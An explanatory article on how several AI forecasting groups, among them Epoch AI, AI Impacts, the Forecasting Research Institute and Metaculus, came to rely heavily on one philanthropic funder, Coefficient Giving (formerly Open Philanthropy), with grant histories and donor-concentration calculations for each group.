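# The dependence of AI forecasting groups on one philanthropic funder

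## Who forecasts AI progress, and which funder do they share?

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate how fast artificial intelligence will improve, when it will be able to do particular things, and how it will affect work, security and the economy. Estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability, such as doing most human work, are called AI timelines. Some forecasters extend past trends in computing power or test scores. Others collect judgements from AI researchers, people with good forecasting records, or anyone who registers on a website. Ministries, newspapers, AI companies and charitable donors use the results, most of them without paying. One American grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), has largely funded several of the best-known groups.

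### The forecasting groups

Epoch AI supplies much of the raw data for AI forecasts. According to its *Making sense of AI*, the nonprofit started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered information on hundreds of machine learning models, and it became an organisation after their 2022 paper on trends in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) did well. Its staff now keep databases of AI models, the chips and data centres behind them, and the money invested in them. They also test new models, write their own tests, such as FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and build economic models, including one of what would happen if AI automated remote work. Much of this work is measurement, but anyone forecasting whether training runs can keep growing until 2030 needs such numbers, and Epoch has published its own analysis of that question. It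 writes for people who make decisions about AI in government and business.

AI Impacts does narrower work. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, and a few colleagues survey people who publish AI research about when they expect machines to manage particular tasks and how likely they think very bad outcomes are. Their 2023 survey drew 2,778 respondents. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years sooner than in a similar survey a year before. Journalists and officials quote these surveys as the opinion of the field, which is fair, though people who are good at building AI systems may not be good at predicting them.

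The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped found, studies forecasting methods and produces forecasts. Tetlock's earlier work popularized the term "superforecaster" for a person with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. In 2022 FRI ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated the probabilities of catastrophes from AI, pandemics and nuclear war, then tried to persuade one another. It has since set up a standing panel of AI experts who periodically answer new questions, and a benchmark that measures how well AI models forecast. FRI writes for policymakers and for other researchers who want to know which kinds of forecaster to trust.

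Metaculus is a public website where anyone can put a probability on a question, such as whether an AI system will pass a given test by a given date. The site combines the answers into a community forecast and scores each participant once the outcome is clear. Unlike traders in a prediction market, participants do not bet money. Metaculus runs question series on AI progress and tournaments in which AI systems forecast against one another and against experienced people. Other organisations can sponsor tournaments on questions of interest to them.

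The AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, also forecasts AI progress but has received most of its money from other donors.

### The funder

Coefficient Giving began, under earlier names, as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Coefficient Giving became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Its dozen or so causes include AI, malaria, farm animal welfare, housing policy and biosecurity.

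Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Coefficient Giving has given $7 billion to date, most of it from Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune. Before the organisation changed its name, Open Philanthropy's *Governance* stated that the couple also covered its running costs, and that Good Ventures had no employees and relied on the research and recommendations of Open Philanthropy's staff. The organisation's communications director wrote in Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that for most of its history it had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures".

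Because of that arrangement, the funder usually says that it "recommends" a grant rather than "makes" one. A member of staff investigates a group and proposes a sum, and a separate legal body that holds the money then awards it. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists several such bodies: the Good Ventures Foundation; a public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors; a social welfare organisation, an American legal form with more freedom to lobby than a charity; and donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor suggests gifts. Two forecasting groups could therefore receive money on the advice of the same programme officer and name different donors in their financial accounts. Anyone who adds up the funder's share of a group's income has to check who recommended each grant as well as which body awarded it.

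The word "recommends" also suggests more distance between adviser and donor than there is. Tuna chairs both of the organisation's main boards, one for the company that employs the grantmakers and one for the research nonprofit beside it. Moskovitz sits on both as well, so the couple hold two of the four seats on each. Their foundation is also the organisation's largest funding partner. In global health, for example, the funder promised a further $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in November 2026, and *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) attributes the faster giving primarily to the couple's own wish to spend sooner. The overall pace of spending therefore depends heavily on two people, though this does not mean that they pick forecasting grants one by one.

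Coefficient Giving took its current name on 18 November 2025 and changed its structure slightly. It announced that its programmes would become pooled funds, each for one cause, that several donors could pay into (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It invited people looking to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch. It had already tried the model with a fund against lead poisoning, which brought in twelve partners and over $125 million, and with another for economic growth. Donors who would rather decide for themselves can ask for a tailored list of possible grants. Coefficient Giving also suggests this option for areas where it sees particular value in having a wider range of funders.

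In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that the organisation had directed over $1 billion in 2025. Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the amount they gave the year before. On those round figures, Good Ventures still supplied about 80% of the money. The total covers every cause, and the best-known pooled funds are for lead exposure and economic growth, so other donors' share of AI grants could be quite different.

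The number of donors behind a fund may matter less to a forecasting group than the number of people who decide where the money goes. When ten donors pay into one pool, they in effect let the same grantmakers choose for all of them. The pool protects the group if one donor has a bad year on the stock market, but it offers little protection if the grantmakers lose interest in forecasting, because the group then loses all ten donors' support at once.

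Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has supported AI forecasting mainly through two programmes. In February 2024 it announced that it had made forecasting an official focus area, with two full-time staff. *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) lists Metaculus and FRI among the groups it had already supported. The forecasting programme later became the Forecasting Fund, which Coefficient Giving closed in March 2026. The funder's larger programme on advanced AI, now called Navigating Transformative AI, has also paid for much AI forecasting and still does.

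The funder's AI giving has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025 across technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and training them), with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. In August 2026 alone, the funder committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. As recently as March, Berger warned in the letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. Semafor expects the organisation to give $2 billion this year across all causes, so AI safety would be about half of the total if both projections hold.

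Forecasting is a small part of the funder's giving. The groups' yearly budgets run to millions of dollars, so a grant that decides whether one of them can keep its staff is a very small share of spending for the funder, which depends very little on the groups in return.

### Kinds of payment, and the shortage of customers

How freely a group can use its money depends on the type of funding. A group can spend a general support grant on any of its work, including salaries, rent and a database that nobody outside requested. It chooses its own questions from month to month, although the funder can still decline to renew the grant. A project grant pays for one named piece of work, such as a survey or tournament, and ends when that work does. Under a contract, a client buys something specific, such as a report or a model evaluation, and the group books the payment as earnings. The client normally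 sets the question.

A grant can work much like a contract, because a funder with firm ideas may attach so many expectations that the recipient is in effect working to order. Berger raised this risk in the CEO's letter, writing that he wanted to avoid the habit of slotting grantees into the funder's own vision, "almost like subcontractors". His letter is a statement of intent from the party that holds the power in the relationship.

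Epoch AI earns some money from contracts but still relies on donors to keep going. Companies, nonprofits and government bodies commission research, model evaluations and advice from it, and its partners include Stanford University's AI Index and the British government's technology department. It publishes its research openly by default.

Economists would call a public forecast a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and once it is online, people can read it without paying. Suppose a survey costs $500,000 to run and is worth $20,000 to each of a hundred organisations. Its total value is $2 million, but no single organisation would pay $500,000 for something worth $20,000 to it, and each would rather wait for another to pay and then read the result free. Coefficient Giving argues that philanthropy has a reason to fund early-stage research and development because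 the benefits are diffuse and "hard to monetize", and nearly the same reasoning applies to forecasts.

Long-range forecasts are also hard for buyers to check. A probability for 2040 can't be compared with the outcome until then, so for now a buyer can judge it only by the forecaster's methods and record on shorter-range questions.

Forecasting groups could raise some revenue by putting their reports behind a paywall. Market research firms sell private reports on chips and data centres, so some people will pay to know where AI is heading, provided their competitors can't get the same report for free. Free publication is therefore a bigger obstacle to earning revenue than lack of demand. But a group that wants to inform public debate, for example by helping parliamentary committees, would give up a large part of its purpose if it charged for its main findings.

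The groups' largest funder also uses their work, which is unusual for a donor, and some of its own decisions depend on what they find. Tereick described grantmakers who predict the outcomes of the grants they approve, and a forecasting team that managed forecasting services for colleagues as well as making grants. When Berger explained in the letter why rapid AI progress had come to look to him like the default path, he cited Epoch's index of AI capabilities. He also wrote that new models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters or subject experts had predicted, and linked to FRI's research.

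A group that depends on one main donor may not survive if that donor stops funding it. It may drift towards questions that interest the donor and away from those that its own researchers or the public would have chosen. It may also soften, delay or withhold findings that the donor would not welcome.

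## How did one funder come to pay for so much of this work?

Open Philanthropy's first payments to AI forecasters were small. In December 2016 it gave AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, $32,000 to work on strategic questions about the risks of advanced AI. It gave the group another $100,000 over two years in June 2018, and $50,000 more in November 2020. The three grants came to $182,000 in four years, perhaps enough to employ one researcher part time.

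In 2016 Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced AI a high priority because it thought the problem was important, money could help, and few others were funding work on it. The last reason helps explain why it later funded so much AI forecasting, since a donor that looks for work nobody else supports will usually become the main funder of whatever it picks, at least until others arrive.

Open Philanthropy reasoned in much the same way about Philip Tetlock, who later helped found FRI. After Tetlock wrote about a project idea on Twitter in December 2015, it contacted him and gave him $500,000 to spend as he liked on forecasting research. He had two projects in mind, neither of them about AI. He wanted to turn pundits' vague predictions into numbers, and to have opponents in polarized debates, such as the one over American health insurance, forecast against each other. Open Philanthropy called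 the grant a one-off outside its focus areas. Tetlock already had $200,000 from another funder and was talking to more, and Open Philanthropy admitted that its grant might just replace money from other funders.

The funder also wanted to improve its own forecasting. In March 2016 three of its staff asked Tetlock for advice, which Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Philip Tetlock, March 8, 2016* (2016) summarizes. He suggested that they forecast nearer events that would show whether the world was on the path they expected. If AI was about to disrupt the labour market, for example, they might expect to see driverless Ubers by the end of 2017. Another option was to co-sponsor a public forecasting site and add their own questions, as *The Economist* had done.

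### The first AI tournament

Three years later Open Philanthropy did roughly that. In July 2019 it agreed to a $100,000 contract with Metaculus for forecasts about machine learning, on the recommendation of Carl Shulman, an outside adviser. In March 2021 it added two contracts with Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests. It paid Hypermind $121,124 to work with Metaculus on an AI tournament, and its *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* (2021) lists a further $147,180 for forecasts on AI development.

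Metaculus opened its side of the tournament in December 2020. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Metaculus offered $50,000 in prizes and said it hoped to build "a highly accurate map of the future of AI". Participants forecast benchmark scores, computing power, the number of papers in particular research fields, and economic measures such as the stock market value of technology companies. Some questions closed within months and others looked more than six years ahead.

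The forecasts were not especially good. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. A score of zero meant that a forecast was no better than treating every value in a question's range as equally likely. The Metaculus forecast averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for all comparable questions on the site. An earlier, smaller round with top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety specialists scored 1.77. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the questions may have been harder than usual. The analysis was published a year after Open Philanthropy made its first large grant to Metaculus, so it could not have informed that decision.

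By the spring of 2021, Open Philanthropy had spent about $550,000 on AI forecasting through the AI Impacts grants and the three tournament contracts. It had given nearly four times as much to Tetlock's more general research, following the first $500,000 with $1.55 million for a system meant to reward careful reasoning in group discussions.

### Why the funder wanted forecasts

A donor who expects human-level AI in ten years should spend differently from one who expects it in fifty. If it is ten years away, a scholarship for a first-year student may come too late to help, and funding people who are already researchers looks better. AI timelines therefore mattered a good deal to Open Philanthropy's AI giving, and its staff tried to estimate them.

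Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, wrote the best-known of these reports in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the world economy, and when someone would be able to afford it. She based the computation estimate on the human brain and biological evolution, which she called biological anchors. Her colleague Tom Davidson published a different kind of estimate in 2021, based on how long researchers tend to take to reach ambitious goals. He later worked on takeoff speeds, or how quickly AI would go from doing a modest share of human work to doing nearly all of it.

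These reports need a lot of data. Cotra's method requires knowing how much computation past models took to train, how fast the price of computation is falling, how quickly programmers learn to do more with less of it, and how much companies are prepared to spend. The forecast date depends on each of these numbers. In 2021 Epoch's founders, then volunteers, started collecting several of them. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records a first grant of $1.96 million in June 2022 for a group that studied trends in machine learning and forecast transformative AI, work similar to what Cotra and Davidson were doing in-house. Open Philanthropy later added $188,558 for Epoch's "worldview investigations", a phrase it also used for its own research into the beliefs about AI that guide its giving.

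In one case, Open Philanthropy named Davidson and Cotra, who wrote its internal reports, as the investigators of an outside grant, made to AI Impacts in 2020. The grant was only $50,000, so it shows a link between the internal research and the outside funding but little about the link's strength. Open Philanthropy had been funding AI Impacts since 2016, well before Cotra's report, so the internal reports can't have created its interest in outside forecasts, though they gave it a more exact idea of what it needed.

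Open Philanthropy also paid outsiders to check its staff's work. It agreed a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of Tetlock's earlier research team. Under the contract, superforecasters would review a report by Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy analyst, on whether power-seeking AI could threaten humanity's survival, and make their own predictions on the questions he had answered. They also forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any work a person can, would arrive. The review cost more than AI Impacts' first three grants combined.

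In 2024, an Open Philanthropy staff member confirmed that informing the funder's own decisions was "part of the motivation for past grants", in reply to readers' questions under the forum version of Tereick's announcement of the forecasting programme. Some grants had other purposes, as Tetlock's early projects show. But Open Philanthropy had an unusual reason to fund AI forecasting in particular, because it would have wanted many of the results even if nobody else had read them.

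### The expansion of 2021 to 2023

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy gave Tetlock's team $275,000 for a detailed plan for a possible tournament on distant and hard-to-define events (*University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning*, 2021). FRI ran its tournament on catastrophic risks between June and October 2022. Schukraft (2023) wrote in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that Open Philanthropy gave no money specifically for it. That is compatible with the planning grant, but the funder was clearly interested in this kind of tournament before FRI held one.

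The large grants came in 2022. In May Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus $5.5 million to improve its platform and services, 55 times the value of the 2019 contract. It expected the work to provide better planning tools for itself, its grantees and many others. In June Epoch received its first grant, and Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts $364,893, twice as much as it had given the group in all previous years (*AI Impacts — General Support*, 2022). In December Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to FRI, eventually worth $6.3 million over three years, for a new forecasting platform and for experiments on forecasting methods.

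These awards total about $14.1 million over eight months, roughly five times what the funder had given to Tetlock's research, AI Impacts and the AI tournament since 2016. FRI and Metaculus had each done smaller work for the funder first, so the early payments to them look like trials that went well enough, but Epoch had received nothing from the funder before.

The kind of payment also changed. In 2019 Open Philanthropy bought a set of forecasts from Metaculus, which would have lost one customer if Open Philanthropy had bought no more. By the end of 2022 Open Philanthropy was paying for software development at Metaculus and several years of research at FRI, and giving general support to Epoch and AI Impacts. Groups use grants like these to hire people, so they need a similar sum when the grant ends, and the obvious donor to ask is the one who gave the last grant.

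More general support followed, including $6.9 million from Open Philanthropy to Epoch in a grant labelled 2023, more than three times the first one. Open Philanthropy also lists $620,000 for AI Impacts from the same year, and a separate $345,000 for its survey of AI researchers. Metaculus received $3 million from Good Ventures in April 2023 (*Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)*), eleven months after receiving the $5.5 million.

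### The second funder that failed

For most of 2022, it seemed that another large funder would join Open Philanthropy in supporting this work. The Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started in February of that year, according to Longterm Wiki's *Announcing the Future Fund*, and planned to give away hundreds of millions of dollars, with AI safety among its priorities.

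The Future Fund soon needed forecasts too. In September 2022, Beckstead and colleagues' *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* invited the public to change the fund's mind about AI. Beckstead gave a 20% chance that AGI, defined as AI that could replace human workers in any job for $25 an hour or less, would arrive by 2043. The fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this figure down to 10% or up to 45%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It offered similar prizes for changing its estimate of the risk that humanity would lose control of AGI. According to the announcement, better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

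The fund also hired a panel of superforecasters to check its judging. It conceded that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on a cause would admit it was a mistake. Few donors have so plainly described the problem forecasters face when their funder already holds a view.

But the fund was less independent of Open Philanthropy in its ideas about AI than in its finances. Beckstead's explanation of the estimates relied mainly on Open Philanthropy's own reports, including Cotra's on biological anchors and Davidson's from 2021, which put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%. Beckstead acknowledged relying heavily on these reports, and said this was because they were very good and were the ones Beckstead knew. If the Future Fund had survived, forecasting groups would have had a second place to apply for money, but they would probably have met many of the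 same assumptions there.

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and the prizes almost certainly went unpaid. Open Philanthropy, which had welcomed the contest, replaced it with its own and called the new one the "spiritual successor" to the original (Open Philanthropy 2023). The new contest offered $225,000 in total, less than a sixth of the Future Fund's largest single prize. Schukraft reported 135 entries and a further $75,000 award to FRI in recognition of its tournament.

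The collapse explains only part of Open Philanthropy's dominance. Open Philanthropy made its first large grants to Metaculus and Epoch in May and June 2022, when the Future Fund was still making grants, so it was not filling a gap. FRI's $6.3 million, Epoch's $6.9 million and a further $3 million for Metaculus came after the collapse. In November, the Future Fund, the one other donor with similar interests and comparable means, disappeared just as several groups had grown too large to run on small donations.

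### Governments and universities

American intelligence agencies had paid for serious forecasting research before Open Philanthropy did. Tetlock had spent about two decades collecting predictions from political experts and found that they often did little better than chance, and worse than simple extrapolation. According to Open Philanthropy, this alarmed people in the intelligence community. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the agencies, set up forecasting tournaments, which Tetlock's team easily won. The team reportedly beat even analysts with access to classified information, although a commenter on the forum version of Tereick's announcement cited a later review that rejects this comparison.

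Much of what FRI and Metaculus do is based on research from IARPA's forecasting tournaments. Tetlock's team learned that an hour's training makes people more accurate, that some people stay accurate year after year, and that the best forecasters improve when they work in teams. But IARPA's questions were about geopolitics, because an agency will pay to improve the predictions its own analysts have to make, and in the early 2010s hardly any of them had to predict when machines would match human workers. When the tournaments ended, the winning team became a company, Good Judgment Inc., and Tetlock looked for donors.

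By 2024, Open Philanthropy had even helped pay for forecasting work that one would expect the government to fund. Tereick's list of the forecasting projects it had supported includes ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that does research for American intelligence and security agencies.

Universities mostly hosted this work rather than funding it. The University of Pennsylvania employed Tetlock, but Open Philanthropy paid for the projects described above. A professor can study forecasting methods and publish the results in journals, but an academic department seems less likely to employ permanent staff to update a database of AI chips every month or run a public website, because neither counts for much towards a research career.

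### The forecasting programme and its critics

Until 2023 Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, under Luke Muehlhauser, handled forecasting grants alongside its other work. Tereick joined in August 2023 to lead forecasting as a separate programme, and Javier Prieto moved over from Muehlhauser's team. Tereick wrote that the programme's main aim was to help forecasting improve high-stakes decisions, either by persuading decision-makers to use it or by producing accurate forecasts on questions that could change their decisions. Tereick was unsure which kind of project would work best and expected to pay for several. The four kinds Open Philanthropy named were forecasting platforms and tools, research on methods, tournaments on crucial questions, and projects to get institutions to adopt numerical forecasts.

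Many commenters were sceptical. Tereick had posted the announcement on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Forecasting is a popular pastime there, and several commenters saw this popularity as the problem. One, who ranked first on the forecasting site Manifold and had made tens of thousands of dollars betting on another site, compared forecasting to the card game Magic: The Gathering, as something fun and loosely related to useful things. Another asked whether FRI had any paying clients, and how much Metaculus earned from clients as opposed to grants.

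A Metaculus employee replied by asking why a group trying to reduce catastrophic risks should look for commercial clients. The critics answered that thousands of firms depend on knowing the future, and that some would pay for the forecasts if they were useful. This is a fair test for a forecast of next year's interest rates, but it works less well for a free public estimate of AI timelines, which anyone can read without paying. The funder also raised free-riding in its reply, and said that forecasting had taken only about 1% of its spending and that this share was unlikely to change dramatically. Staff also conceded that this kind of forecasting had been less successful than one might have expected ten years earlier.

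The doubts about AI work were weaker. One commenter, who did AI forecasting research and belonged to a well-known forecasting team, thought most of the funder's forecasting grants were much less valuable than its AI safety grants, but excluded Epoch from that comparison because they saw its work as more about AI than forecasting. Another guessed that research on AI timelines had redirected more charitable money in recent years than any other research. So the critics were mainly objecting to forecasting as a cause in its own right, which the new programme had been set up to support.

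One reader who agreed with a critic said they did so "at the risk of damaging my networks". They later explained that they meant the natural risk of publicly disagreeing with a major funder, even one with a reputation for taking criticism well. This was a single remark in a thread where others, including some who worked in forecasting, criticized the funder bluntly and at length. But the thread would not show whether other people kept quiet because they wanted a grant.

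The programme made the largest award of all in February 2025, when Open Philanthropy (2025) recommended $10.1 million over three years for FRI, partly for research on how to forecast existential risks and spot early warning signs. Metaculus had received another $2.75 million in April 2024, which brought its five awards since 2019, as listed by Open Philanthropy, to $11.9 million. These sums don't show how much of each group's income came from Open Philanthropy, since some of the groups had other donors.

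The funder's AI programme also kept paying for forecasts. It gave Metaculus $532,400 of that total for tournaments, and Open Philanthropy recommended $1.07 million over two years for FRI's panel of AI experts. Open Philanthropy also gave FRI $100,000 towards a test of how well language models forecast, after inviting proposals for tests of AI systems on real-world tasks. By 2025, FRI and Metaculus had each received money from two of the funder's programmes, which had different budgets and reasons for giving.

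## How much of each group's money comes from that funder?

Two measures show how much a group's income depends on a few sources. The first, the largest-donor share, is the percentage of the group's income that comes from its biggest donor. If a group raises $1 million and its biggest donor gives $600,000 of that, the share is 60%.

That figure leaves out where the other $400,000 came from. One rich person may have given all of it, or forty people may have given $10,000 each. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms control a market, takes every source into account:

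H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one source's fraction of the total. A group with a single donor scores 1, and a group with ten equal donors scores 0.1. In the example, the index is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 if one other donor gives the rest, and 0.36 + 40 × 0.01² = 0.364 if forty donors split it equally. Because the shares are squared, a donor who gives nine-tenths of the money accounts for almost all of the index, which then adds little to the plain share.

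Both measures depend on what counts as one source. It makes most sense to count a grantmaker once, even if its money comes through several legal bodies, because the same staff make the decision. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a grant process in which several independent assessors recommend donations. It also counts once under this rule, although its grants are funded by more than one donor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has long supplied most of its money.

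### Epoch AI

Epoch publishes better figures than any of the other groups. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, with the month and nearly always the sum. Added up by year, the list looks like this:

| Year | From the funder | From other listed donors | Funder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1,960,000 | $0 | 100% |
| 2023 | $7,111,123 | $100,000 | 98.6% |
| 2024 | $4,132,488 | $80,000 | 98.1% |
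| 2025 | $8,570,000 | $1,385,000 | 86.1% |
| 2026 | $26,072,096 | $646,000 | 97.6% |
| Total | $47,845,707 | $2,211,000 | 95.6% |

Amounts are stated for seven other donors. SFF gave $646,000 in two payments in 2026, most of it Dustin Moskovitz's money, and Tallinn gave $600,000 separately. Likith Govindaiah gave $400,000, Leopold Aschenbrenner $200,000, Sentinel Bio $165,000 and Girish Sastry $100,000. Carl Shulman, the outside adviser who had recommended Open Philanthropy's first contract with Metaculus, also gave $100,000.

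The largest donor's share is 47,845,707 ÷ 50,056,707, or 95.6%. The Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the donors' squared shares, is 0.914. The funder accounts for 0.9136 of that, and the other seven donors together account for 0.0004.

The list leaves out donations under $70,000, and Epoch gives no sum for the pilot of a new mathematics benchmark that Schmidt Sciences paid for in December 2025. But the missing amounts would have to total about $3.1 million to bring the funder's share below 90%, and more than $45 million to bring it below half.

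Epoch's largest grant, $22.7 million in October 2026, makes up 45% of all the listed money. Without the 2026 gifts, the funder's share is 93.3% and the index is 0.87, so Epoch was already this dependent on the funder before that grant.

Client income makes more difference. Epoch AI (2026) reports raising $10.3 million in 2025 "from donors and collaborators", which seems to include client payments as well as gifts. The funder's $8.57 million is 83% of that total, which lowers the index to about 0.70. Subtracting the other listed gifts as well leaves only about $345,000 from Schmidt Sciences, small donors, and the clients who commissioned 13 research projects and consultations that year. That is surprisingly little, given that the clients included Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia.

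Epoch AI says it raised 40% more in 2025 than in 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $7.4 million. The funder's listed grant for 2024 was $4.1 million, or 56% of that total. Roughly $3.1 million came from sources not on the donor list. OpenAI's commission for the FrontierMath benchmark, which Epoch dates to 2024/25, could explain much of it, but Epoch doesn't publish its prices. Epoch may also have counted an instalment of the funder's $6.9 million grant from 2023 in the 2024 total, which would put the funder's real share above 56%.

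Epoch may have booked some of the money in a different year from the one on its list, so it is safer to combine 2024 and 2025. Epoch raised about $17.7 million over the two years, and $12.7 million of that (72%) came from the funder. The index for the combined years is between 0.52 and 0.56, depending on how many clients paid the unexplained part.

A third method spreads each grant over the period it pays for. Epoch doesn't state how long its grants last, so the periods have to be guessed. The funder's main grants came in April 2023, April 2024, April 2025 and October 2026. If each one lasted until the next, a quarter of the 2024 grant and half of the 2025 grant count toward 2025. Together with a small project grant, that makes about $5.4 million, and the funder's share of Epoch's 2025 income drops from 83% to 76%.

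The October 2026 grant is more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025, so it presumably covers several years too. If it runs for three years, only a twelfth of it falls in 2026, and counting only that part lowers the funder's share of all listed gifts through the end of 2026 from 95.6% to 92.4%.

Donors and recipients don't always date a gift the same way. Epoch and Open Philanthropy both date the first grant to June 2022. But Epoch dates Tallinn's $600,000 gift to January 2025, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists what looks like the same gift under 2024. Counting it in 2024 raises Open Philanthropy's share of listed gifts in 2025 from 86% to 92% and lowers its 2024 share from 98% to 86%. The total doesn't change, but these shifts are a good reason to distrust any figure for a single year.

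Tax returns don't yet show how much of Epoch's money comes from the funder. Until early 2025, Epoch worked under a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives money and employs staff for a project with no legal entity of its own. Epoch's independent nonprofit legally existed in 2024 but handled hardly any of the money. Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, which reproduces the nonprofit's return for that year, lists revenue of $180,010, of which $100,000 was fees. Fees were therefore more than half of the nonprofit's revenue, but that share can't be applied to Epoch as a whole.

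Epoch also invests part of its funds in shares, including those of semiconductor and AI companies. Any gains are income, but they aren't in its donor list and don't appear to be in the total it says it raised.

### AI Impacts

AI Impacts has relied much less on Open Philanthropy. A wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists the group's income up to July 2022: more than $450,000 from SFF, $250,000 from the Future Fund, a little over $180,000 from Open Philanthropy, and $75,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which passes on donations from the movement's supporters. Open Philanthropy gave about 19% of this total.

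This tally has been a fair basis for saying that SFF was the larger supporter, but it was out of date by the time its editors finished it. It omits the $364,893 that Open Philanthropy awarded in June 2022. With that grant included, Open Philanthropy had given about 41% and SFF 34%. (The grants that SFF itself lists up to then come to $433,000, slightly less than the wiki's figure, but the difference is too small to matter.)

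The lead has changed several times since. SFF gave $546,000 later in 2022, which put it well ahead again. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $620,000 in general support over two years, plus the $345,000 for the survey of AI researchers, which Open Philanthropy dates to August. SFF gave $341,000 in the second half of that year. By the end of 2023, Open Philanthropy had given $1.51 million in total and SFF had given $1.32 million. SFF gave another $351,000 in 2026, bringing its total to $1.67 million.

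About $3.5 million of the money has a known source. SFF gave 48% of it, the funder 43%, the Future Fund 7% and Effective Altruism Funds 2%. The Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, is 0.42, close to the 0.5 it would be if two donors had each given half.

Which source ranks first depends on small choices of method. Leaving out the survey grant, which paid for one piece of work, lowers the funder's share to 37%. Counting the $239,000 that Moskovitz gave through SFF in 2026 as the funder's money raises it to 50%. If we count by donor instead of by grant process, Tallinn's own gifts come to about $1.1 million, or 31%, because other donors paid for the rest of SFF's grants.

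None of this can be checked against AI Impacts' own accounts, because it has none. Its donation page directs gifts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety nonprofit, which sets them aside for AI Impacts. The page also names past supporters, including the Future of Life Institute and a company called Fathom Computing, and mentions "other private donors", but gives no amounts. Any unlisted gifts would lower the funder's share further.

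### The Forecasting Research Institute

FRI is easier to study in one respect, because it files a full tax return. Siviq reproduces the 2024 return, which shows donations of $5.35 million in 2022, $225,000 in 2023 and $3.01 million in 2024, a total of $8.59 million. FRI reported no income from clients in 2023 or 2024, and its only other sizeable income was $83,000 from investments in 2024. So for FRI, unlike Epoch, the funder's share of donations is very nearly its share of income.

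American charities don't have to name their donors publicly, and the public copies of their tax returns leave the names out, so this estimate relies on the funder's own records. In December 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) that eventually totaled $6,305,675. If FRI recorded all of that as revenue by the end of 2024, it made up 73% of the donations FRI received from 2022 through 2024.

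The tax return provides a check on this. American charities must calculate how much each large private donor's gifts exceed 2% of the charity's total support. For FRI, 2% was about $174,000, and the total excess was $5.95 million. If only one donor was over the limit, that donor gave both amounts combined, about $6.12 million, or 71% of all donations. This is within $200,000 of the December 2022 grants, so the donor was very probably Good Ventures. Two or more donors could have produced the same excess, but that would be quite a coincidence.

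The true share could be higher. The funder uses several legal entities, and any money it sent to FRI through a public charity would not count towards the excess, because the rule ignores gifts from public charities. Open Philanthropy also recommended $1.07 million for FRI's panel of AI experts and gave $100,000 for the test of language models, on top of the $75,000 contest prize. If FRI recorded all three awards by the end of 2024, the funder's share for the period was 88%.

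FRI's figures also show that a share calculated from a single year can be badly wrong. Granted's *Forecasting Research Institute*, which draws on private foundations' tax returns, lists two payments from the Good Ventures Foundation in 2023, of $2.7 million and $150,000. Together they are nearly thirteen times the donations FRI reported for that year. Charities that use FRI's kind of accounting normally record a grant when the donor promises it, so FRI had presumably recorded most of this money in 2022. Granted lists no other private foundation among FRI's donors.

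The December 2022 grants were for three years, or about $2.1 million a year if spread evenly. FRI spent $1.4 million in 2023 and $2.3 million in 2024, so the grants could have covered all of its spending in 2023 and 92% in 2024. Those spending figures exclude about $511,000 of donated services and facilities, which FRI's audited accounts for 2024 valued separately.

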